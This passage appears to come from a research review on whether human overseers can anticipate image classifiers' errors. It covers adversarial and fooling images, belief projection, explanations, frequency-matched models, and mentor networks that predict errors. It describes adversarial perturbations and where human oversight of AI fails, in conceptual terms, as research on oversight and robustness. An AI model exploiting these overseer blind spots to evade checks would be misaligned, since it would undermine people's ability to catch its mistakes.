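$$P(k \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(k = 1) \approx 0.45, \qquad k \sim \text{Binomial}(48, 1/48)$$

where k is the number of matches. The actual figures of 88 and 90 per cent are far above 45 per cent, so the agreement is real. But not one of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched AlexNet on half of the pictures.

Agreement also varied greatly between images. The "chainlink fence" image looks like a chainlink fence, and people usually chose that label. The "computer keyboard" image has rows of rectangles, which suggest a keyboard among other things. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and that the short lists of labels made those guesses look better than they were.

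They tested this in five experiments of their own. The first had 200 participants, ten of the fooling images and four labels per image, so chance was 25 per cent. When the other three labels were random, people agreed with AlexNet 49.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers picked labels that shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent. For example, AlexNet classified an orange curve as a volcano, and the competing labels were lighter, missile and table lamp. AlexNet's confidence in its own label was above 99 per cent, even with 999 alternatives.

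In the second experiment, a separate group first picked the best and worst of several fooling images for each category. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, even though the network classified both confidently. In the third experiment, people chose from ten labels. Agreement averaged 26 per cent for images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet, but was close to the 10 per cent expected by chance for images made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits.

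For the fourth experiment, the researchers generated new static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18. People chose which of three images matched a label and did no better than chance, and no single image produced agreement significantly above chance. In the last experiment, at least nine of ten networks gave each image the same label with high confidence, but people faced with similar-looking alternatives chose that label slightly less often than expected by chance.

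Firestone reviewed the critique for the journal *eLife*, which published the exchange alongside the paper. He argues that the 2019 paper had set out to refute a narrower claim, made by the creators of the fooling images, that the images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Mean agreement was above chance in all eight experiments, so that claim was wrong even by the critics' own measure. Firestone also objects that researchers who choose the competing labels by eye are bound to find labels that other people like too. Experiment 2 had already shown that closer alternatives reduce agreement. He does accept that performance in the fourth experiment was genuinely at chance.

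Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the results refute the narrow claim, but noted that Zhou and Firestone had also described the agreement as "surprisingly universal" and as evidence of shared visual features.

Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. For an overseer, average accuracy matters more than the number of people who beat chance. Picking the right label from 48 one time in ten shows some insight, but the other nine forecasts are wrong. The choice of alternatives also matters, because a classifier may have 1,000 labels and an overseer will rarely have only two to choose from. Zhou and Firestone reply that context sometimes narrows the options. Someone who notices odd marks on a speed-limit sign knows that the classifier will probably report another speed.

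The two sides also disagree about why people cannot decipher some adversarial images. In one well-known example, tiny changes to every pixel of a panda photograph make a network label it "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered photograph. They attribute this to the limits of human acuity and contrast sensitivity, and to screens, since some perturbations are too small to change any displayed pixel. Dujmović and colleagues answer that a single algorithm can produce both images that people can decipher and images that they cannot. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore. Acuity can therefore explain only some of the failures, most plausibly those that involve very faint or very fine detail.

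### Unaltered photographs that fool classifiers

Ordinary photographs are a better test for most overseers, and some fool classifiers without any tampering. To collect these natural adversarial images, researchers downloaded photographs for each ImageNet category and deleted those that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Many of the remaining photographs also fool other networks.

In *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), Nartker, Zhou and Firestone report five experiments with such photographs. A classifier might mistake a bird casting a shadow for a sundial, for example, or a straw beach umbrella for a broom. In the first experiment, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they also predicted how the machines would misclassify them. This takes more than noticing that a picture is an unusual example of its category, which would not tell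 anyone that the umbrella would be mistaken for a broom.

The first four experiments gave people two options. In the fifth, photographs appeared one by one in a stream, as they might for someone monitoring a system, and people could still anticipate misclassifications. Nartker and colleagues suggest that ordinary people can sense how hard a photograph is to classify. These experiments are the most favourable evidence that people can anticipate errors before they happen. Unlike the experiments with fooling images, they cover both whether a classifier will fail and which label it will give.

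### Expecting a classifier to see what people see

Other experiments, also with unaltered photographs, are much less encouraging. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, 76 people predicted ResNet-50's answers without help. Each person saw about 150 photographs and chose between two labels for each. One photograph showed a barn that ResNet-50 had classified as a flagpole. The instructions warned that the "robot" sometimes makes mistakes, but participants never learned whether their predictions were right.

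The experiment included twice as many errors as correct answers, so that three kinds of predictor would get very different scores:

| Predictor | Correct answers predicted | Errors predicted | All predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recognises every picture and expects the classifier to agree | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Knows exactly what the classifier will do | 100% | 100% | 100% |
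| Actual participants | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |

The participants most resembled the second kind of predictor. The researchers call this tendency belief projection. If people project their beliefs, knowing a category well should help them predict the classifier's correct answers but make them worse at predicting its errors. For example, someone who knows dogs well can easily tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier and will expect the classifier to do so too. They will be less open to the possibility of a mistake than someone who cannot tell the two breeds apart.

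Folke and colleagues found an even stronger version of the pattern. They tested 160 people on 89 photographs from 30 categories. A third were ordinary ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, nearly a third were ordinary ones it got wrong, and the rest were natural adversarial images. Participants chose between the correct label and ResNet-50's wrong one or, when ResNet-50 had been right, between its label and the category most easily confused with it.

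The results come as coefficients of a logistic regression, which a standard formula converts to percentages:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here z is the sum of the coefficients that apply. For natural adversarial images without explanations, z is −1.06, which gives 26 per cent for a typical participant and category. The corresponding figures are 27 per cent for errors on ordinary photographs and 97 per cent for correct answers. People were therefore about as bad at anticipating errors on ordinary photographs as on adversarial images. Yang and colleagues also found no clear difference between the two in a pilot for a later experiment with 89 photographs.

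People's predictions do contain some information about when ResNet-50 will fail, however, so projection alone does not explain them. A person who picked the correct label 85 per cent of the time, whether or not ResNet-50 did, would predict 85 per cent of its correct answers and 15 per cent of its errors. The participants in the belief-projection experiment predicted 33 per cent of the errors, about twice as many. In Folke and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives 3 per cent, but participants predicted at least 26 per cent.

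This may help reconcile these results with those of *When will AI misclassify?*. People may sense which of two photographs is harder for a classifier but still expect it to succeed on both. If so, their insight would show when they compare photographs, but most of it would not show when the correct label is one of their options.

But some correctly predicted errors may not reflect insight into the classifier. A participant who mistakes a silky terrier for a Yorkshire terrier, as the classifier did, will predict the classifier's label without realising that it is wrong. Showing people the correct label removes this ambiguity. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) did this in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, where participants saw labelled pictures one at a time and predicted whether a classifier would label each correctly.

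### Blur and other changes to a picture

Projecting human perception onto a classifier should be most misleading when a change to a picture barely affects people but badly affects the classifier. Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, looked for such cases using pictures from ten categories of tools. They applied 17 visual transformations and tested people and six popular classifiers on the results.

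None of the transformations substantially impaired human recognition, and people mostly erred by confusing tools with similar functions. Almost all of the transformations harmed nearly every classifier's performance, often catastrophically. People's expectations of how well the classifiers would perform were closer to the pattern of human errors than to the classifiers' actual performance. This is the most direct evidence that people use their own difficulties to predict a machine's, because it compares their expectations with both human and machine results. Training classifiers on transformed pictures improved their performance but did not eliminate the errors.

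Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, explains why blur is likely to give people wrong expectations. Because people process coarse structure first, they can recognise a blurry figure as a person without being able to tell the person's age. The same blur can severely impair a classifier, but someone who recognises the figure at once has no reason to suspect a problem. Mueller uses the term "cognitive anthropomorphism" for the general habit of expecting artificial intelligence to work like human intelligence.

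People prefer labels of middling generality, such as "pliers", to "tool" or "needlenose pliers". The standard ImageNet categories include more than 100 kinds of dog but no plain "dog", so a classifier trained on them has to give an unfamiliar dog the name of some breed. A label such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" can then suggest a precision that the classifier does not have. The commercial systems in Mueller's tests sometimes gave labels that were too general, such as "product" or "metal" for a noisy picture of a hammer. So even someone who foresees that a classifier will struggle with a picture may have little chance of guessing its answer.

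Mueller describes three remedies: changing the AI, training the user, or changing how the two interact. Frequency matching is a way of changing the AI. Mueller warns that making a system fail as people do may be the wrong goal, because people adopt AI systems to do some things better than humans, and imitating human weaknesses could waste that advantage. When a limitation is easy to state, training users takes less effort than changing the system. For example, a user who has seen a system fail on several blurred pictures can learn not to rely on it for such pictures.

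### Whether explanations help

Researchers have tried to correct people's expectations by explaining a classifier's decisions. The two most common kinds of explanation are example pictures and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the decision. Folke and colleagues produced both with a method called Bayesian Teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson for a simulated learner:

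$$P_{\text{teacher}}(D \mid c, x) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(c \mid D, x)$$

In this formula, x is the picture, c is ResNet-50's label for it, and D is a set of four example pictures, two from each category. The better a set of examples leads the learner to ResNet-50's label, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The researchers drew 200 candidate sets for each picture and trained a simplified copy of ResNet-50 on them until one set gave the target label a probability above 0.8. The saliency maps apply the same idea to pixels, weighting each pixel by the probability that showing it leads to the network's answer.

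Forty people saw no explanation, 40 saw saliency maps, 40 saw examples and 40 saw both. Converting the regression coefficients gives these rates of correct prediction:

| Explanation | Errors on natural adversarial images | Errors on ordinary images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

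Saliency maps helped most, particularly on natural adversarial images, perhaps because the maps show when a classifier is responding to something odd. Folke and colleagues describe the maps' benefit on these images as about four times that of examples, but judging by the coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, it was only a little more than twice as large. Adding examples to the maps gave no further benefit. Even with the best explanations, people predicted the classifier's errors no better than a coin toss would, though they still predicted nearly all of its correct answers.

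There was a similar trade-off in the belief-projection experiment. The 66 people who saw both examples and saliency maps predicted more of the errors than people without help (44.0 per cent against 32.5), but fewer of the correct answers (78.9 per cent against 85.3). Saliency maps were most useful for spotting errors in familiar categories. For example, a person who knows what barns look like can notice that ResNet-50 was responding mainly to the weathervane. Examples were more useful for predicting correct answers in unfamiliar categories.

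Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the experiment, it was wrong on two-thirds of the pictures. If ResNet-50 were right on 90 per cent of pictures and people predicted its errors and correct answers as accurately as before, unaided people would make 80 per cent of their predictions correctly and those with explanations only 75 per cent. Someone who always expected the right answer would score 90 per cent. With the same accuracy rates, explanations raise the overall score only when the classifier is wrong on more than about 36 per cent of pictures. An overseer might still accept a lower score, since missing an error is usually worse than checking a correct answer.

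Other experiments give mixed results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps helped people predict a network's output for new pictures, but people were still right only 60.7 per cent of the time. They predicted 43.8 per cent of the cases where the network missed something and 49.2 per cent of its false alarms. Hua Shen and Ting-Hao Huang found in 2020 that machine-made visual interpretations lowered people's accuracy at guessing a classifier's wrong label from 0.73 to 0.63. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, lists a 2018 experiment by Stock and Cisse in which the maps made people agree more with a classifier's wrong labels for adversarial images, so explanations can evidently make a mistake look reasonable.

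Most of these explanations are also of limited use for anticipating errors, because Folke and colleagues chose each set of examples to lead the learner to the label that ResNet-50 had already given. An overseer who had such an explanation could simply read the label. The explanations help people anticipate errors only if they learn something that carries over to new pictures, so the result for new pictures matters more than its modest size suggests.

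Saliency maps are also poorly suited to showing which spatial frequencies a classifier relies on, because they can highlight only features that occupy a particular region of the picture. A map that highlights a dog's body looks much the same whether the classifier used the dog's outline or the texture of its fur.

### The age of the classifiers

LeNet dates from the 1990s, AlexNet from 2012, and Inception V3 and ResNet-50 from 2015. Mueller and colleagues' six classifiers were available by 2020. Models have improved a lot since then, and some of the failures people could not foresee may have disappeared. Failures on blurred images are a likely example, since blur only slightly reduced the accuracy of the OpenCLIP model in Wolff and colleagues' experiment.

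The errors of newer models could be easier or harder to anticipate. Projection leads people to expect a model to be right, so it would cause fewer wrong predictions overall with a model that is right more often. But the natural adversarial images in these experiments are ones that ResNet-50 in particular gets wrong, so people's success with them is weak evidence of how well they would anticipate a stronger model's rarer mistakes. Because projection is a human habit, it is more likely to have persisted than any measured rate of success, although years of using AI may have changed what people expect from it.

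## Would more human-like errors be easier to anticipate, and to catch?

More human-like errors would probably be slightly easier to anticipate but harder to catch. Suppose an overseer expects a model to fail on exactly the pictures she would get wrong herself. Calculations from Wolff and colleagues' scores suggest that 73 per cent of her predictions would be right for the original model and 75 per cent for the blurred one. But the share of pictures that she and the model both get wrong would rise from 11 to 15 per cent, and she could not correct the model on those. No published study appears to have tested this directly by asking people to predict the errors of a frequency-matched model.

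### From expectations to predictions

If people expect a model to fail where they would, a developer could improve an overseer's predictions by making the model fail in the same cases, without teaching the overseer anything about the model.

This inference requires overseers to predict a model's errors from their own responses, because they do not know what the average person would see in a picture. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* reports this pattern for economic decisions, where participants' predictions of an AI's choice in a given problem were highly correlated with their own choices in that problem.

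The evidence from pictures fits the inference less well. In the projection experiments, people mostly expected a classifier to agree with them, and so to be right. To predict a failure, an overseer has to notice that she finds an image difficult and take that as a sign that the model may get it wrong. She may still misjudge how badly the model will do, since Xu and colleagues found that human accuracy varied less between types of distortion than model accuracy did.

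*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which compared how easily people could interpret the features of six vision models, gives little support to the idea that human-like vision makes a model easier to understand. The overlap between the image regions that drove a model and those that people attended to did not correlate significantly with any interpretability score. The correlations were between 0.14 and 0.30, but with only six models they would have had to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The paper concludes that interpretability depends on whether a model organises its features around the same broad categories as people, not on fidelity to fine visual detail. If the same is true of errors, frequency matching makes a model human-like in the wrong respect, but interpreting a feature is a different task from predicting a mistake.

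### An overseer who predicts from her own failures

The possible gain can be worked out from accuracy and kappa. Let the overseer's accuracy be q = 0.72, the human average on the benchmark, and the model's accuracy be p. She predicts failure on exactly the pictures she would get wrong. Her prediction is right when she and the model are both right or both wrong, which is the observed agreement in the formula for kappa. Rearranging that formula, where p_exp is the agreement expected by chance, gives

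$$p_{\text{obs}} = p_{\text{exp}} + \kappa(1 - p_{\text{exp}})$$

Let b be the share of pictures that both get wrong. They are then both right on a share p + q − 1 + b, so

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p + q - 1 + 2b, \qquad b = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + 1 - p - q}{2}$$

For the original model, p is 0.78 and kappa is 0.28. Chance agreement is 0.78 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.28 = 0.623. The observed agreement is therefore 0.623 + 0.28 × 0.377 = 0.729, and b is 0.114. The table shows the same calculation for the blurred model and for a second person, using the averages that Wolff and colleagues report.

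| | Original model | Blurred model | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kappa with the overseer | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Both wrong | 11.4% | 15.3% | 16.5% |
| Only the model (or other person) wrong | 10.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Only the overseer wrong | 16.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Her predictions that are right | 72.9% | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| Right if she always predicted success | 78% | 72% | 72% |

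Blurring makes her warnings more reliable. When she expects the model to fail, it now does so 55 per cent of the time, up from 41 per cent. But the blurred model makes more errors altogether, so the share she foresees barely changes, from 52 to 55 per cent, and the errors she doesn't expect rise from 10.6 to 12.7 per cent of all pictures. Her overall score improves only because she raises fewer false alarms.

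About half of the rise in shared errors, from 11.4 to 15.3 per cent of pictures, comes from the model's lower accuracy rather than from its errors becoming more human-like. If blurring had lowered the model's accuracy to 0.72 but left kappa at 0.28, she and the model would both have been wrong on 13.5 per cent of pictures.

An overseer who always predicted success would be right 78 per cent of the time with the original model and 72 per cent with the blurred one. This is better than predicting from her own failures with the original model, but worse with the blurred one. If she uses the better strategy for each model, blurring makes the model harder to predict, as her score falls from 78 to 74.6 per cent. But always predicting success finds no errors. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures she correctly predicts. Always predicting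 success scores 50 per cent on this measure. Predicting from her own failures scores 65.4 per cent for the original model, 68.5 for the blurred one and 71.5 for another person.

These figures are illustrative, because the benchmark averages kappa over people, distortion strengths and datasets, and the formula does not hold for averages. For example, if the overseer and the blurred model were both 95 per cent accurate on an easy half of the pictures and 49 per cent accurate on a hard half, their average accuracy would still be 72 per cent. With a kappa of 0.37 in each half, they would both be wrong on 18.6 per cent of all pictures, rather than the 15.3 per cent the formula gives when applied to the averages.

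The calculation also overestimates how well an overseer would do, because it assumes she knows exactly which pictures she would misread. A real overseer would miss every picture she confidently misreads. The accuracy of 0.72 also comes from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Someone with more time would make fewer errors, so she would have fewer of her own to use in anticipating the model's.

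### The errors that two observers share

This overseer foresees errors only on pictures that she would also get wrong, so she may suspect a problem but cannot supply the right answer. The main objection to making errors more human-like is that an overseer is least able to catch the errors she shares with a model.

If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either the overseer or the model gave it, the pair would be right on 88.6 per cent of pictures with the original model and 84.7 per cent with the blurred one. Blurring therefore lowers the pair's best possible accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

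Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, measured this limit by comparing crowdworkers with 13 classifiers on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories. The workers' labels were right about 82 per cent of the time. The classifiers had learned from similar human labels and were 84.5 to 90 per cent accurate. They tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they had different architectures or had learned from different people's labels, but their mistakes differed from people's.

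One standard classifier was right 84.96 per cent of the time. A perfect judge choosing between its answer and one person's would be right 95.82 per cent of the time. Choosing between its answer and the best classifier's, the judge would be right only 92.34 per cent of the time, although the best classifier was about eight points more accurate than the person. These figures imply a kappa of only about 0.1 between the person and the first classifier. If kappa had been 0.37, as it was for the blurred model, the judge's accuracy with the person's answers would have fallen to about 92.1 per cent, and the person would have added no more than the best classifier did.

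CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so they can contain at most 16 cycles across their width. People and classifiers still misclassified different images, which suggests that removing fine detail does not guarantee human-like errors. But some of the disagreement may come from careless labelling.

Liu and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't require a perfect judge. They used the person's answer whenever the classifier's confidence was 0.6 or lower. This raised the first classifier's accuracy by 5.09 points, compared with 2.37 points for the best pairing with another classifier. They chose the 0.6 threshold by comparing results on the test pictures, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

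A formula from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, shows how the benefit depends on similarity. They asked 145 people to classify noisy photographs in 16 categories and to rate their confidence, and gave the same photographs to five convolutional networks. They then combined pairs of answers, weighting each by its confidence. For two observers of equal ability, the strength of the combined evidence is

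$$r = \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Here a/σ is the strength of either observer's evidence alone, and ρ is the correlation between their underlying confidence scores. The pair is more accurate when r is larger. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network and about 0.7 between two people, so pairing a person with a network makes the evidence 1.20 times as strong, while pairing two people makes it only 1.08 times as strong. If a network resembled people as closely as they resemble each other, pairing it with a person would give less than half the benefit.

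Similarity matters less when the person and the model differ greatly in ability. In the full formula, a higher correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only if the ratio of the weaker observer's ability to the stronger's exceeds ρ. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that an AI adviser should be accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible, and they note that this conflicts with the aim of modelling human vision. A model useful for studying how people see may therefore be poorly suited to advising them.

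### What people do when a model agrees with them

In practice, shared errors may be even harder to catch than these calculations imply, because an overseer who sees the model's answer may take agreement as confirmation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with help from several AI systems. Overall, the teams failed to adopt correct AI advice on 3.9 per cent of the occasions when it would have helped, but this figure rose to 64.5 per cent when one AI system confirmed the team's wrong answer.

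Seeing the model's answer can also lead people to make errors they would not have made alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans or deceptive behaviour by AI agents. Without help, groups of three people were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that the model Sonnet got wrong. When people instead chose from up to three candidate answers that Sonnet had written, the figure was 20.6 per cent. Accuracy rose on the questions that Sonnet got right, so the overall score hardly changed. The comparison was not a controlled test of the help, and none of the tasks was image classification.

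This is a reason for someone overseeing a frequency-matched model to record her own answer before she sees the model's. Otherwise she may miss some errors even on pictures she would have read correctly on her own.

### Sending difficult pictures to a second check

Supporters of human-like errors can reply that an overseer can manage a weakness more easily if she knows about it, even if she shares it with the model. For example, if she knows that she and the model both do badly on blurred night-time photographs, she can send them to someone with more time or a better camera without knowing the right answer herself.

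The worked example supports this reply only in part. Suppose the overseer sends every picture she would get wrong to a checker who is always right, and accepts the model's answer on the rest. She sends 28 per cent of the pictures with either model, and more of those checks find an error with the blurred model. But the errors she did not expect go unchecked, so 12.7 per cent of all final answers are wrong with the blurred model, compared with 10.6 per cent with the original.

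The loss of accuracy causes this result. A model with the original accuracy of 0.78 and the blurred model's kappa of 0.37 would leave only 8.9 per cent of answers wrong. Frequency matching would then help with both the warnings and the final answers, but blurring has not produced such a model.

The second check also has to fail on different pictures from the first. By the same arithmetic, another person with the same brief view would get 59 per cent of the overseer's difficult pictures wrong. A longer look would be better. Running the original model on the sharp picture might be too, but the benchmark averages don't show how often that model is right when the overseer and the blurred model are both wrong.

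Attempts to divide work between people and AI have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues' confidence threshold worked well on small photographs. In Shi and colleagues' tasks, unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 per cent. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings, and for each kept the selection rule that did best on the test questions. Even these rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of people or AI alone, because they did not identify reliably enough which questions to give to people.

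A warning can also lose its value if the person double-checking sees the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 questions that a system passed to people because the AI was unsure. The AI was wrong on 76. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points, not a significant gain, where it was wrong.

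### Trust and unexpected errors

Agreement can still be useful if it makes people trust a model enough to take its good advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, built a mathematical model of this effect. In their model, a person who feels confident ignores the AI. A person who feels unsure follows it with probability r, which equals the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with them. The error rate on the unsure cases is therefore

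$$r\,e_{\text{AI}} + (1-r)\,e_{\text{human}}$$

where the e terms are the error rates of the AI and the person on those cases. Suppose an unsure person is wrong half the time and the AI only 20 per cent of the time. If the AI agrees with the person on 90 per cent of confident cases, the error rate on unsure cases is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 23 per cent. If the AI also failed half the time on the unsure cases, the error rate would be 50 per cent however much the person trusted it.

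So a model helps by agreeing with people where they are confident and by being more accurate than they are where they are unsure. Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single AI model generally cannot be the best at both. They suggest switching between two models, one that imitates people's answers and one that is accurate where people struggle. In simulated decisions based on real data on people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9 per cent over a standard model. By the same logic, a developer could blur the input only for pictures that people find easy, although that would remove most of the shared failures meant to make the model predictable. Another drawback of the approach is that a model that imitates confident people will also agree with them when they are confidently wrong.

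Errors on easy tasks may damage trust less than Amin and colleagues assume. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from simple chains of three boxes to chains of seven with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

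More errors led to lower bids, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids after errors on easy diagrams (an average of $0.23) were not significantly different from bids after errors on hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.161). Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

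Anthis and colleagues explain the result by separating two properties of an error pattern. Alignment is how well the pattern fits what people already expect, and clarity is how certain people are about where the tool will fail. People rely without hesitation on a calculator, which is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the experiment, either pattern was easy to notice because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and the errors clustered at one end. Participants may therefore have learned the unexpected pattern as easily as the expected one.

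If this explanation is right, an overseer could do as well with a strange model whose failures follow a simple rule as with a human-like one. But it is difficult to learn from examples that a model relies on fine detail, because people cannot easily see which frequencies it uses to identify a picture. Frequency matching is more useful here than in a task where anyone can count the boxes. The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers created the errors themselves and tested hypotheses about the bids, not about how well people predicted the failures.

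### Correcting the least human errors

Another approach changes only the answers that people would find strangest, without altering the model's vision. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) defines an error as non-human if it crosses a major boundary, such as mistaking a cat for a dog or a malignant growth for a benign one. Confusing two breeds of dog counts as human-like. This definition depends only on the labels, and the paper acknowledges that people also make some of the medical errors counted as non-human.

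Their system works in steps:

1. A ResNet-50 classifies the picture and gives a probability for every label.
2. A second program uses those probabilities to estimate whether the answer is wrong.
3. If it flags an error, a third program estimates whether the error crosses the major boundary.
4. If so, the system switches to the most probable label on the other side. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

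The table gives the number of errors before and after correction. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient for step 2, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Pictures | Non-human errors | Human-like errors | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (18,500) | 1,843 to 1,702 | 2,437 to 2,435 | 0.32 |
| Skin lesions (1,512) | 220 to 145 | 94 to 105 | 0.42 |
| Prostate tissue (2,122) | 191 to 167 | 479 to 487 | 0.09 |

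Accuracy rose on all three sets, so making errors more human-like does not always require a less accurate model. But the 34 per cent fall in non-human errors on skin lesions came entirely from cases where the classifier called benign lesions malignant, which fell from 153 to 75. The more dangerous errors, where it called malignant lesions benign, rose from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, the system did reduce missed cancers, from 136 to 115.

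Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did not test whether people could anticipate or catch the errors that remain after correction. In pet images, correction removes mistakes almost anyone would notice and leaves confusions between breeds that only an expert would catch. That is worthwhile when breed errors do little harm. In medicine, a reviewer may be unable to spot either kind of error, so the benefit depends on how serious the remaining ones are.

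### Letting a second model predict the errors

An overseer could also use another network to predict errors. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained networks they call mentors to predict whether a fixed image classifier would classify an image correctly. A mentor receives only the image, so it can predict an error before the classifier has run.

Each mentor learned two tasks. One was to reproduce the probabilities that the mentee gave to every label, and the other was to predict whether its answer would be right. The total loss was

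$$L = \alpha L_r + (1-\alpha)L_d, \qquad \alpha = (n/N)^q$$

where L_d measures the mismatch in probabilities, L_r the mistakes in predicting right or wrong, n the current round of training and N the total number of rounds. The exponent q sets how quickly the emphasis shifts from imitating the mentee to predicting its errors. In one test on CIFAR-10, removing the imitation task reduced balanced accuracy from 64.9 to 59.3 per cent.

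Mentors learned most from adversarial images with very small perturbations, and much less from images with strong ones. Han and Zhang suggest that slightly perturbed images lie close to the boundaries between the mentee's categories and so show where its answer changes. On CIFAR-10, the mentors' balanced accuracy fell from 74.3 per cent to 49.7 per cent, about chance, when the maximum perturbation rose from 1/255 to 8/255.

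The best mentor, a vision transformer, predicted the errors of a ResNet-50 on ordinary, distorted and adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures with a balanced accuracy of 70.4 per cent. A simple threshold on the ResNet-50's own confidence scored 65.1 per cent, but this method requires running the classifier first. Unaided people in the belief-projection experiment scored 58.9 per cent, and the idealised overseer of the blurred model scored 68.5 per cent. These figures come from different pictures, so they give only a rough ranking.

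A mentor model can predict a classifier's errors even if the classifier does not resemble a person. Mentors trained on a ResNet-50's errors predicted a vision transformer's errors almost as well, and the reverse was also true, which suggests that networks trained on the same pictures share many weaknesses. A mentor might therefore predict some errors that an overseer would never expect from her own experience. But she would have to accept its warnings without knowing the reason for them, and nearly a third of its predictions would be wrong on a balanced set of successes and failures.

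## Does human-like frequency use make a model harder to attack?

Human-like frequency use does little by itself to make a model harder to attack. Networks that resist adversarial perturbations tend to rely on lower spatial frequencies than ordinary networks. In one set of networks trained to imitate the human brain, robustness also correlated almost perfectly with use of the frequency band that people need for recognition. But when researchers trained networks to rely more on that band, they became easier to attack. Training networks to rely on the lowest frequencies helped only modestly.

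### Robust networks and low frequencies

Much of the case for a link between frequency use and robustness to attack comes from networks that imitate animal brains. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested two of them in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. One was a ResNet-18 trained to represent two images similarly when a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) responded to them similarly. The other was a VGG19, an older convolutional network, trained to predict the responses of monkey V1.

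For each test picture, the researchers chose a wrong label at random and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it. The median l-infinity size of these perturbations was 1.25/255 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 2.89/255 for the mouse-guided one. For the VGG19, monkey data raised the median from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255.

The researchers then used hybrid pictures to find out which frequencies the networks relied on. They took the frequencies up to a boundary f_mix from one picture and the rest from a picture of a different category:

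$$\tilde I_{\text{hybrid}} = M\,\tilde I_{\text{low}} + (1-M)\,\tilde I_{\text{high}}, \qquad M(f) = \begin{cases}1 & \|f\| \le f_{\text{mix}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The tildes mark Fourier transforms. When the boundary is very low, almost everything comes from the second picture, and a network gives that picture's label. As the boundary rises, the network's answer changes to the first picture's label. The reversal frequency is the boundary at which the two labels are equally probable. A network with a low reversal frequency needs only a little coarse structure from the first picture to give that picture's label.

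Mouse data lowered the reversal frequency from 0.528 to 0.371 of the highest frequency the pixels can represent along one side, or from about 8.4 to 5.9 cycles per image in these 32-pixel pictures. Monkey data lowered it only from 0.426 to 0.376. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the animals' eyesight. At the sizes the animals saw, mouse V1 neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and monkey V1 neurons about 16.3. Monkey vision is much closer to human vision, yet the monkey data produced the smaller shift and the smaller gain in robustness. This fits poorly with the idea that human-like frequency use is what protects a network, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two networks also differed in design and training pictures.

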